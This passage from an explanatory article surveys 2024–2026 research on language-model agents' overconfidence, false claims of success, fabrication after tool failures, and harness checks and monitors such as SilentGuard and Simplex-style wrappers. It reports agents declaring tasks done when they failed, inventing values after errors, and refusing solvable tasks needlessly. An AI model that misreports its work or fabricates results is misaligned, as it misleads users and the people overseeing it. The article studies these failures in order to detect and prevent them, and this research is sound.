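When the reviewer was asked to look for bugs instead of being asked whether the solution was correct, the share of failures that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by almost the same amount, which reduced its overconfidence but didn't help it pick out the failures. The other two models seemed to get better at picking them out, but the sample was too small to be sure.

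More recent models show the same overconfidence on command-line tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a large model with publicly available weights, with two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. On two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2's forecasts exceeded its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points. The gaps were 22 and 24 points for Tmax-9B, and 38 and 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. The study included no leading proprietary models.

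Two of its examples show how little a single forecast can reveal. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another, Qwen3.5-9B predicted a more realistic 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, but when it reviewed those attempts, it judged 31 of them successful.

### Training an agent to predict failure

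Training can make forecasts more accurate. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a single-author preprint from October 2026, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, to state its confidence at every step. Once an attempt ended, each of its steps earned a reward for accuracy:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. If an attempt has a 30% chance of success, stating a confidence of 0.3 earns an average reward of 0.79, while stating 0.9 earns only 0.43. Stating the true probability always earns the highest average, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

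In ALFWorld, the simulator of household tasks, the method reduced the average gap between the agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate from 42 percentage points to below 12. The trained agent completed tasks at least as well as before.

Most of the improvement came from recognising difficult tasks. From its first step, the trained agent could often identify a task it was going to fail, but it was much worse at predicting which of several attempts at the same task would fail. Recognising difficult tasks helps a company decide which jobs to give the agent, but the agent needs to be able to tell which attempts will fail if it is to stop one that is going badly.

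A high AUROC can also come from a simple clue. On recorded ALFWorld attempts, training raised the agent's AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79, perhaps because long attempts tend to fail. The trained agent may therefore have based its predictions partly on how long it had been working.

### Recognising an impossible task

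Saying that a task is impossible is a judgment about the task, unlike a forecast of one's own failure. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, could identify impossible problems in Blocksworld, a planning domain in which a robot hand stacks blocks. They made 100 problems impossible by adding a condition that contradicted the rest of the goal, then repeated the test with random strings in place of meaningful names.

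| o1-preview's response to an impossible problem | Meaningful names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Said that it was impossible | 27% | 16% |
| Returned an empty plan | 19% | 5% |
| Returned a full plan | 54% | 79% |

An empty plan is wrong because it means the goal has already been achieved. The model never labelled a solvable problem impossible when the names were meaningful, but it did so for 11.5% of solvable problems when the names were random. Earlier language models had almost never labelled any problem impossible, solvable or not.

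These results are now mainly of historical interest, because o1-preview is two years old and much stronger models have replaced it. But they show that a model can gain the ability to refuse and start refusing needlessly at the same time.

A complete classical planner can prove that a Blocksworld problem has no solution. The number of states is finite, so its systematic search eventually either finds a plan or examines every reachable state without meeting the goal, in which case no plan exists. Five blocks have 501 possible arrangements, or 866 states if we include those in which the hand is holding a block. A computer can check that many almost instantly.

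This proof applies only to the planner's model, so a planner whose model leaves out the truck's arrival could prove that an ordinary delivery is impossible. The search also has to finish before the planner can prove that a problem is unsolvable. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, ran a search with a fixed budget on 200 Blocksworld problems. It solved 126, and they left the other 74 unlabelled instead of calling them unsolvable.

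They then gave a language model solvable problems, with the option of answering that there was no plan. As they replaced more of the vocabulary with meaningless names, the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, but the model never chose that option. It produced more bad plans without signalling any difficulty. Since every problem had a solution, "no plan" would have been a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model can recognise impossible problems.

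### Missing tools and contradictory instructions

Other tests of 2026 models use more practical tasks. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that several strong models had completed and removed the tools that every successful attempt had used. An agent can't take a payment, for example, without a payment tool. People checked a sample of 283 altered tasks and confirmed that about 94% were impossible.

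The researchers gave 1,036 of these tasks to nine models and told them to judge whether each task was feasible and stop if a necessary tool was missing. GPT-5.5 did best but continued in 23.5% of cases on average, while Qwen3.5-9B continued in 73.9%. Dividing the work between a planning agent and an executing agent reduced the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. These figures don't count needless refusals, so an agent that refused every task would score a perfect 0%.

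*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent can complete one task in each pair. The other has a single change, such as a missing detail or contradictory records, that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%.

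Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models may not mean much.

Some agents recognised the problem only after they had done damage. In one example, a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent cancels the flight and finds no suitable replacement. It honestly reports that the rebooking failed, but the traveller no longer has a flight. A hierarchical planner that finished its plan before acting would have looked for the new seat first, if its model included seat availability.

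### Claiming success after a failure

An agent may also fail a task but report success. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that it has processed a refund when the airline's database has no record of one. The paper, accepted by a workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference, measures how often false success occurs in two sets of simulated tasks.

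The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Advani collected 9,876 attempts by eight models: GPT-5.2, GLM-5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two Qwen models. The benchmark compares the final state of the system with the correct one, and 1,730 attempts failed this check.

Advani then sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message.

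1. If the message contained a claim of completion, such as "successfully" or "has been processed", and no admission of failure, he counted it as a false success.
2. If it contained wording such as "I cannot" or "transferred to a human", and no claim of completion, he counted it as an honest failure.
3. If it contained both kinds of wording or neither, he counted it as ambiguous.

When people checked 200 of the false successes and honest failures, they agreed with the labels in 91.5% of cases. The rules are still fairly crude. For example, they count "shall I proceed?" as a sign of honest failure, although an agent that asks this may not know anything has gone wrong.

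| Domain | Failed attempts | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecoms | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The percentages are shares of failed attempts. False successes made up about 6% of all attempts, so most claims of success would still have been true. But a customer who hears that a refund has gone through can't tell from the message whether it has.

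False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of the failures of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. In the failed attempts Advani examined, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to use its reasoning to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The rate may be low in telecoms because the simulated customer in that domain can check the state of the system independently, which makes a false claim harder to sustain. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has only one domain of this kind and it also differs from the rest in other ways.

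The second set of tasks, AppWorld, involves personal apps for things like email, payments and music. Agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani didn't have to interpret their wording. He left out two of the four agent designs because they always write "success" when they finish, so their status is no evidence of their judgement. He also excluded attempts that ended without a status. Among the 1,879 failed attempts left after these exclusions, agents had marked 1,425 as successful, a false success rate of 75.8%. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, all of them old by 2026.

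### Asking another model to check

Developers often use a second language model as a judge, which reads the record of an attempt and decides whether it succeeded. Advani tested five judges with five prompts on tau2-bench. None had an AUROC above 0.65 for distinguishing false successes from real ones. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents had not seen, didn't help. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only the sequence of commands, the best score for distinguishing false successes from honest failures was 0.54.

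The judges seemed to treat confident language as evidence of success. When they compared two failed attempts, they usually rated the one where the agent reported failure as more likely to have failed. This makes them least useful for silent failures, which come with a confident message. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and stronger models might do better.

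A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it had not been trained on. If people reviewed the 10% of attempts it ranked as most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the flagged attempts would be false alarms. The classifier performed almost as well without the final message, so it did not depend only on the phrases Advani had used to define the labels. But its AUROC fell to about 0.7 or lower when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on shop conversations, or the reverse. It detected patterns typical of false successes in one setting and could not check whether a refund existed.

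### Measuring before claiming success

In computer-aided design, software can check an agent's claim directly by measuring the part the agent designed. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, asked agents to write code for mechanical parts such as flanges, brackets and stepped shafts. They tested four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max) on 13 tasks. Each model attempted every task three times in each setup, for a total of 156 attempts per setup.

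The researchers counted a failure as silent when the code produced a valid solid and the agent declared it done, but at least one measurement was wrong. They did not count crashes or code that produced no valid solid, because those failures are easy to detect.

In the basic setup, the agent wrote its code once and reported whether the part was done. In a second setup, a program built the part and returned its measurements, but not the target values or a verdict. The agent could revise its code, and the program would not accept a claim of completion until the agent had seen measurements of the final version. A third setup returned the same measurements but accepted a claim even if the agent had changed its code since the last measurement. A fourth setup used the same model in separate planning, coding and checking roles.

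| Setup | Silent failures out of 156 | Claims that were correct | Attempts that produced a correct part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measurements | 22 | 64% | 64% |
| Measurements required before a claim | 5 | 96% | 78% |
| Measurements available, claim accepted without them | 14 | 68% | 64% |
| Separate checker | 4 | 96% | 62% |

Agents without measurements declared the part done in 98% of attempts, so their claims carried almost no information. Agents that had to see measurements first declared it done in 81% of attempts. The separate checker allowed the claim in only 57% and held back 11 correct parts. It was more cautious, but its claims were no more accurate.

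Comparing the second and third setups suggests that making measurements available is not enough. The difference in silent failures, 5 versus 14, narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, and for two models the researchers ran the two setups three months apart. The difference in how accurate the claims were is much clearer. An agent that changes its code after the last measurement and then reports success is relying on a prediction, like a delivery agent that records a parcel as delivered without checking where the truck is.

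An agent can claim success even when it has measurements that show a failure. DeepSeek-V3.2 designed a cylindrical sleeve with a hole that went only halfway through. The measurements showed the error, and the agent mentioned in its final message that the hole was half the required length, but it still declared the part done with a confidence of 0.60. A program that compared the measurements with the specification could have rejected that claim.

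With only 13 tasks, the study can't show how often agents would fail silently in ordinary engineering work. Many of the silent failures came from one specification, for an L-shaped bracket, that could reasonably be read in two ways. With that specification excluded, requiring measurements reduced silent failures from 16 to 2 out of 144.

The researchers' grading program also missed some failures. One agent designed an 8 mm plate with holes only 5 mm deep, and the original checks did not detect that the holes did not go all the way through. After the researchers tightened the checks and regraded 519 stored attempts, 18 parts that had passed now failed, and 17 of them were silent failures.

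## What does a language-model agent do when a tool fails under it?

The program that measured those mechanical parts was ordinary hand-written software. Most language-model agents combine hand-written tools, including databases, file systems and web services, with a learned model that selects which tool to use and writes the replies to the user. An error stops an ordinary program unless a programmer has arranged otherwise. When a tool sends an error to a language model, the error is added to the conversation as text, and the model keeps generating. The user learns of the error only if the model mentions it in a reply. If the tool returns a wrong result without an error, the model must first detect that something is wrong.

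### Breaking tools on purpose

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied both cases by making tools fail at chosen points. They wrote 30 tasks, whose minimum number of tool calls ranged from two to seven. The tools worked on real files with real access permissions, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Every task had a known answer and a second way to reach it, so a capable agent could recover.

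The experiment used nine kinds of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared on half of all retries, while the other six kinds persisted. Four agents each made 525 attempts with a fault, or 2,100 in total. A language model then compared the final answers with the correct ones. It counted an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. Honest failures included attempts that ended with no answer, as well as those in which the agent openly reported a problem.

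| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. When it failed, it fabricated about half the time, compared with about a third for the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

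The kind of fault also made a large difference.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated or degraded data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Script failed | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
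| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one case of truncated data, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 instead of the correct 48,750. The 38.3% probably understates the danger of this fault, because in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, the tool's output contained nothing to degrade.

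When permission was denied, the agent usually admitted that it had failed, but in 15.3% of these runs it gave the user a fabricated answer even though the tool had returned a loud error.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model. The fault explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, and the model explained 3.8%. Both shares are small, and the model's share depends on which four models they chose.

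### Accepting bad data at first contact

The researchers propose a mechanism they call silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first receives them and bases its answer on them, without repeating the call or mentioning a problem. The researchers contrast this with the idea that agents fabricate after failed retries have confused them or used up their time.

When a tool returned truncated or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Across all persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This second comparison is weaker than it looks because a call that returns truncated data never visibly fails, so those runs fall into the low-retry group even if the agent repeats the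 call.

A more direct test changed only the tool's reply, keeping the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the reply contained misleading partial data, 19.8% when it was empty, and 16.0% when it was an explicit notice that the data were unavailable. The rate for DeepSeek-V4 fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the notice, but the rate for Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest agent, fell only from 37% to 33%.

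When the agents had to act without written reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) also found in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* that an explicit error makes a large difference. They required Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, to call a tool that never returned a usable value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated an unsupported value or invented an excuse for withholding one. None of the model's answers were dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% were when the tool reported success and put the word "REDACTED" where the value should have been.

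Truncated data caused dishonesty in only 3.5% of cases in this test, compared with 38.3% in the other experiment. Here the reply broke off before the requested value, so the model could detect that it was missing, whereas half a table still contains numbers to add up. Truncation seems to be most dangerous when the remaining data can be mistaken for a complete answer.

### Checking the answer against the tools' output

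Kaynar and colleagues also built a Monitor, which uses a second, stronger language model to advise the agent after an error appears. The Monitor checks each answer in four ways before it reaches the user.

1. It looks for the answer's main figures in the tools' outputs.
2. If the answer contains no figures to check, it asks the agent to restate the result.
3. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, it recalculates the result from the rows the agent retrieved. This runs before a missing figure can lead to a rejection, since a correct total may not appear in any output.
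4. A language model checks whether the answer addresses the original question.

The agent may revise a rejected answer once. With the Monitor, the share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and the share of fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. An early version of the Monitor only asked a language model whether each answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, including 39 correct ones and 46 wrong ones.

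The Monitor helped least with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. If the agent receives half a table, its total matches the rows it has, so recalculating the total doesn't reveal the missing rows. The advice also starts only after an error, and the Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

An instruction to report missing data and never invent a value had a similar weakness. It reduced fabrication from 15% to 6% when permission was denied, but fabrication went from 38% to 40% when data was truncated. An agent can't report missing rows if it hasn't detected the gap.

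When the defect is visible, a more specific instruction can work very well. Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin each answer by declaring whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Every tool result in their benchmark was unusable, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction also makes the model reject good data. None of the nine agent frameworks they examined included instructions for what to do when a tool fails.

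### How a loud error reaches the model

An agent can also fail to act on an explicit error because of where the error appears in the conversation. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave a coding agent six tasks that involved fetching data, writing a result file and running tests on it. In one version, the data service refused access. The agent received the refusal in the tool's reply, as usual, but still wrote a result file in 33% of runs with one Qwen model and 50% with a larger one. Since it had no data, it must have invented the contents.

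The researchers then had the software repeat the error in a new message, with a sentence saying that retrying would not help and that the agent should tell the user. In all 12 runs, the agent reported the problem and wrote no file. The test was small, and because it both moved the error and added guidance, it can't separate the effects of the two changes.

In a larger experiment, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after an unfixable error in 95% of cases when the error stayed in the tool's reply. When software meant to help the agent recover deleted the failed call and added a note about it to the user's earlier message, the model stopped in only 2% of cases. When the software kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message, the model stopped every time. Recovery software can therefore remove an error signal that the model was already responding to correctly.

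### Tools that give no error

Agents also need to cope with tools that return wrong results but report success. Many of these tools are application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests with small mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Eleven returned a plausible but wrong result, with no error, for at least one of these requests.

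The most common problem was a misnamed filter. Ten APIs ignored it and returned the count for the unfiltered search. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, returned 2,921,148, about 691 times the correct count of 4,225. Some APIs also ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, or returned fewer records than requested without warning.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined what makes commercial APIs reject bad requests. When the rules for a value were in a form that software could check, a bad value produced an explicit error in all 111 cases. When the rules appeared only in a written description, the request failed silently in 44 of 61 cases. For example, a search for people with the job level "vp" returned 28,417 results, but the same search with "vice_president" returned none and gave no error. In tests with twelve language models, agents noticed such failures in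 12% of cases and never repaired one. In 41% of cases, they told the user that no matching records existed.

These researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose service they used to reach the APIs. That service checks requests before passing them on, so some of the honest errors came from Monid's software and may not reflect how the APIs behave on their own. Still, as with a planner's preconditions, writing down a condition makes a tool fail loudly only if a program checks it.

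### A count that must add up

A wrong count can look perfectly normal, so Dip and colleagues test it by asking the API related questions. Their system, SilentGuard, is part of the harness, the code that carries out the agent's tool calls. It uses a simple identity, in which N is the number of matching records:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a depot has 120 northbound parcels, 30 of them fragile. An agent asks an API how many northbound parcels are fragile, but the API ignores the "fragile" filter.

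| Request | Working API | API that ignores the filter |
|---|---|---|
| North and fragile | 30 | 120 |
| North and not fragile | 90 | 120 |
| North | 120 | 120 |
| Sum of the first two | 120, which matches | 240, which does not match |

SilentGuard repeats this test for every condition in the request, which takes two extra queries per condition. If the count fails twice, the harness removes it from the reply and tells the agent to try another query or say that it can't determine the count. It also rejects any final answer whose count hasn't passed the test.

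A faulty API can still satisfy the identity. Suppose that 10 of the northbound parcels are for zone 1 and 15 are for zone 10, but the API treats "zone 1" as matching anything that begins with "1". It reports 25 parcels in zone 1 and 95 elsewhere. These counts still add up to 120, so the wrong answer passes the check. The identity can also fail on a correct API if some records have no value for a field, or if the total changes between queries.

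### Warning the agent or withholding the result

The researchers tested seven models with publicly available weights on counting questions about 400 synthetic records. They used six kinds of silent fault and compared several ways of acting on the same check.

| What the harness does | Wrong | Correct | Says it can't determine the count | Correct when there is no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
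| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warns and permits the agent to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the count (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

A warning alone had little effect, although the models' responses reflected it. After warnings from an earlier version of the check, their average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 in runs without faults. About 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning. The study counts those answers as wrong, but they were not entirely silent failures, because a careful user would have had some reason to doubt the number.

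Agents can also repeat a tool's error despite signs of doubt in their reasoning. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) put believable wrong answers into web search results, and 14 models passed them on in an average of 68.0% of cases. Some models' reasoning questioned a result or even contained the correct answer, but they still gave the user the wrong one, usually without a warning.

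The harness's warning worked much better when the models were explicitly allowed to abstain, but the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Withholding the count kept that share to at most 3.7% for each of the seven models. The three newer GPT-5.6 models showed a similar pattern, giving wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of faulted runs without protection. A warning reduced the rate to 11.3% for one but left another at 63.2%, while withholding the count kept it to at most 1.4% for all three. The researchers ran these tests on an internal company platform and can't release the logs, so outsiders can't check the results.

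SilentGuard's gain on these tasks comes from abstaining. It almost never recovered the correct count, and it lost most of the correct answers that unprotected agents gave despite the faults. The researchers estimate that if a quarter of runs had a fault, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67% of the time, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. They estimate that agents without it would answer 90% of the time, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong.

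The benefit was also smaller for faults the system was not designed for. The researchers wrote six more kinds of fault and tested the harness on them without a language model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. Every remaining wrong answer came from a fault that the identity could not detect.

Agents did recover when the harness caught the mistake before the request went out. On nine real APIs, with one filter misnamed in the documentation, SilentGuard raised the share of correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from a simpler check that compares each request with the API's published list of parameters. The check turns a silent failure into a loud one by rejecting the wrong name with an error, and on some APIs the agent could find the right name in the list it returned.

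Warnings can also help if they include another way to finish the task. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, attached warnings to suspicious results and listed tools that could help the agent recover. Completion on one set of tasks rose from 10.9% to 28.1%, but the gain disappeared when they removed the list of tools. In the counting tasks, repeating the question only returned the same wrong number.

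### Errors turned into stories

*When Errors Become Narratives* describes failures like these in a personal assistant in daily use. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner messages and summaries. The study covers 22 incidents over eight weeks in 2026, each of which went unnoticed for a time because every automated check passed. In one of them, a loud error became a false news story.

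1. A malformed character in some collected web content cut short a request to a language model.
2. The service rejected the request with an error message.
3. A hand-written logging function sent the message to the same output as the program's results, so another script saved it as data.
4. A language model searching the saved material for themes found the error messages and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
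5. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as part of a routine summary.

The most important repair was to send log messages to a separate output, where no later program would mistake them for data.

Another error reached the owner without the explanation needed to fix it. An evening summary failed for two days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The original response had included the cause, an exhausted free quota at a backup provider, but three pieces of software then handled the error in turn, and each passed on less of the explanation.

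A person reading the assistant's output found roughly 70% of the silent failures, although the system had 4,286 tests and 827 other automated checks. Sixty-seven of those checks had been running empty code for months and could never have failed. The study left out any failure that a test caught immediately, so the 70% doesn't show that people are generally better than tests at catching failures. The study also covers only one system and was written by its operator, who classified the incidents with an AI assistant and no independent reviewer.

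These failures don't all come from the learned part of the agent. A hand-written planner that queried the depot's faulty API for a count would also receive 120 and test its preconditions against that number. If a planner correctly returned no plan, a language model could still hide that failure by telling the customer that the parcel was on its way. To find out whether an agent fails loudly, an engineer has to break each tool on purpose and check what reaches the user.

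## Can explicit conditions give a learned agent a detectable boundary?

SilentGuard puts a hand-written test between a language model and its tools. Engineers have built similar wrappers around robot skills, flight controllers and driverless cars, so that the learned part acts only while explicit conditions hold. (ChatHTN does the reverse, with a hand-written planner that calls a learned model when its methods run out.) Like a planner's preconditions, a wrapper could define a set of situations where a learned policy does not act and a program can report why.

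Four well-known designs check different things.

| Design | What it checks | Where the condition comes from | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation set | Whether a skill may start in the current state | A programmer, or a classifier trained on past attempts | The agent can't choose that skill |
| Simplex architecture | Whether a backup controller could still keep the system safe | Engineers, usually through a proof | The backup controller takes over |
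| Operational design domain | Whether the road, weather and traffic match a written description | The manufacturer | The vehicle moves to a low-risk state, such as a stop |
| Asking for help | Whether the agent is confident enough to act alone | A threshold set from data | A person or a more capable agent decides |

### Where a skill may start

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, usually by choosing one small action at a time. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) added longer courses of action called options. An option has a policy π that chooses the actions, an initiation set I of states in which the agent may start it, and a termination condition β, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

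One of their examples is a hand-written policy for docking a robot with its battery charger. The initiation set I contains only states in which the charger is in sight. The programmer can set the termination probability β to 1 when the robot has docked and also everywhere outside I, so that the charger must be in sight throughout the task as well as at the start, and the option ends if the robot loses sight of it.

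The end of an option doesn't by itself signal failure. β is 1 whether the robot has docked or lost the charger, so another program has to check which happened. Outside the initiation set, the agent simply can't choose the option. Sutton and colleagues also treat single actions as options, and an agent that can always choose those always has something to do. The skill has a boundary, but the agent reports reaching it only if a programmer adds code for that.

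### A wet bottle

Suppose a programmer allows a warehouse robot to use its learned grasping policy only when the object weighs at most 2 kg and the light is at least 200 lux, as measured by a scale and a light sensor.

| Object | Scale reading | Light | Wrapper | What the policy would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry carton | 1.0 kg | 400 lux | Permits | Lift it |
| Carton of tins | 3.0 kg | 400 lux | Refuses | Drop it |
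| Dry carton at dusk | 1.0 kg | 150 lux | Refuses | Lift it |
| Wet glass bottle | 0.8 kg | 400 lux | Permits | Drop it |
| Carton of tins on a faulty scale | 1.5 kg | 400 lux | Permits | Drop it |

The wrapper correctly rejects the carton of tins and needlessly rejects the carton at dusk. The wet bottle satisfies both conditions, and both readings are accurate. But the policy learned from dry objects, so it closes the gripper with its usual force, and the bottle slips without the wrapper producing an error.

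The main objection to wrappers is that they fail loudly only on problems their designers anticipated. This is the qualification problem applied to a policy instead of a planner's action. Wrappers also depend on sensor readings, which can be wrong, as with the faulty scale.

The programmer could add a condition that the surface must be dry, but the robot would then need a way to detect water. A neural network that classifies camera images might mistake a thin film of water for dry glass, or shiny plastic for a wet surface. The new condition would be easy to read, but only as reliable as the classifier.

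### Learning the condition from outcomes

A robot that records which grasps succeed might learn to avoid wet bottles without anyone mentioning water, provided its observations show the difference. Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues, in *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, define the initiation set by the skill's chance of success:

I = {s : P(success from s) > T}

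Here T is a threshold. The applicability region then directly estimates the competence region, whereas a weight limit is only an indirect guide to it.

The usual method trains a classifier on past attempts, labelling each state by whether the attempt reached its goal. This is reasonable for a finished policy, but the labels go out of date while the policy is still learning. If the classifier rules out a state early on, the agent stops trying the skill there and may never discover that the skill has improved. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a 2025 survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning, warns that initiation sets shrink over an agent's lifetime if nothing corrects this. The agent then refuses more and more often to start skills that would have succeeded.

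Bagaria and colleagues estimate the current policy's chance of success and give old failures less weight where that estimate has risen. They also let skills start from some states where the policy's competence is changing or the agent has little experience. In a grid world and the first screen of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, they ran skills from many starting states and compared the results with the classifier's predictions. The ordinary classifier became less accurate over time because it didn't keep up with the improving policy. The new methods were more accurate, and their skills worked from more states.

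Accuracy alone would have been misleading. A classifier that refuses everywhere prevents the agent from practising, so the skill never works and every refusal is correct. The researchers therefore also measured how many states the skill could succeed from.

These tests used states from the same worlds the agents trained in. They don't show what the classifier would do with a wet bottle if every bottle in training had been dry. Statistical detectors trained only on familiar examples have the same limitation.

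### Inspecting the condition and checking the result

A hand-written condition is easier to examine than a learned one. An engineer can test how the wrapper applies the weight limit by putting 1.9 kg and 2.1 kg on the scale, without running the grasping policy. A reviewer who knows nothing about neural networks can read both conditions and ask what happens when an object is wet. The review may still miss a gap, but it gives people a chance to find one before the robot drops a bottle.

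The robot could also check the result of its grasp by lifting the object 2 cm, holding it for a second and measuring the weight in the gripper. If the reading falls, the robot lowers the object and reports a failed grasp. This test detects slipping whatever the cause, including water, oil or an awkward shape.

Suppose 1,000 objects satisfy both entry conditions and the policy drops 40 of them. If the lift test catches 38 of those failures and wrongly rejects 10 good grasps, silent failures fall from 40 to two. The test would still miss a bottle that slips only when the arm swings.

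Lui Sha, the computer scientist behind the Simplex architecture, applies the same idea to software in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Sha imagines a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that engineers have proved correct.

1. The fast program may rearrange the list, but a verified piece of software prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items.
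2. A verified check goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order.
3. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list.

The final list is correct however badly the fast program behaves. Sha points out that even a person could do the fast sorting. The check can guarantee a correct list because the list only needs to have the same items in the right order. Most robot tasks don't have such a short and complete definition of success.

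### Switching to a simpler controller

A program often can't determine whether a command to a physical system is correct. Sha argues that the program can still allow the command if the system will remain stable afterwards. The Simplex architecture, which he described in a 2001 article, applies this rule. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms, keeping the safety of one and gaining the features of the other.

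*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a three-part version of the design for a mobile robot. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives. A high-assurance controller is less capable but keeps the robot safe. A decision module monitors the robot's state and the proposed actions, and switches between the two controllers.

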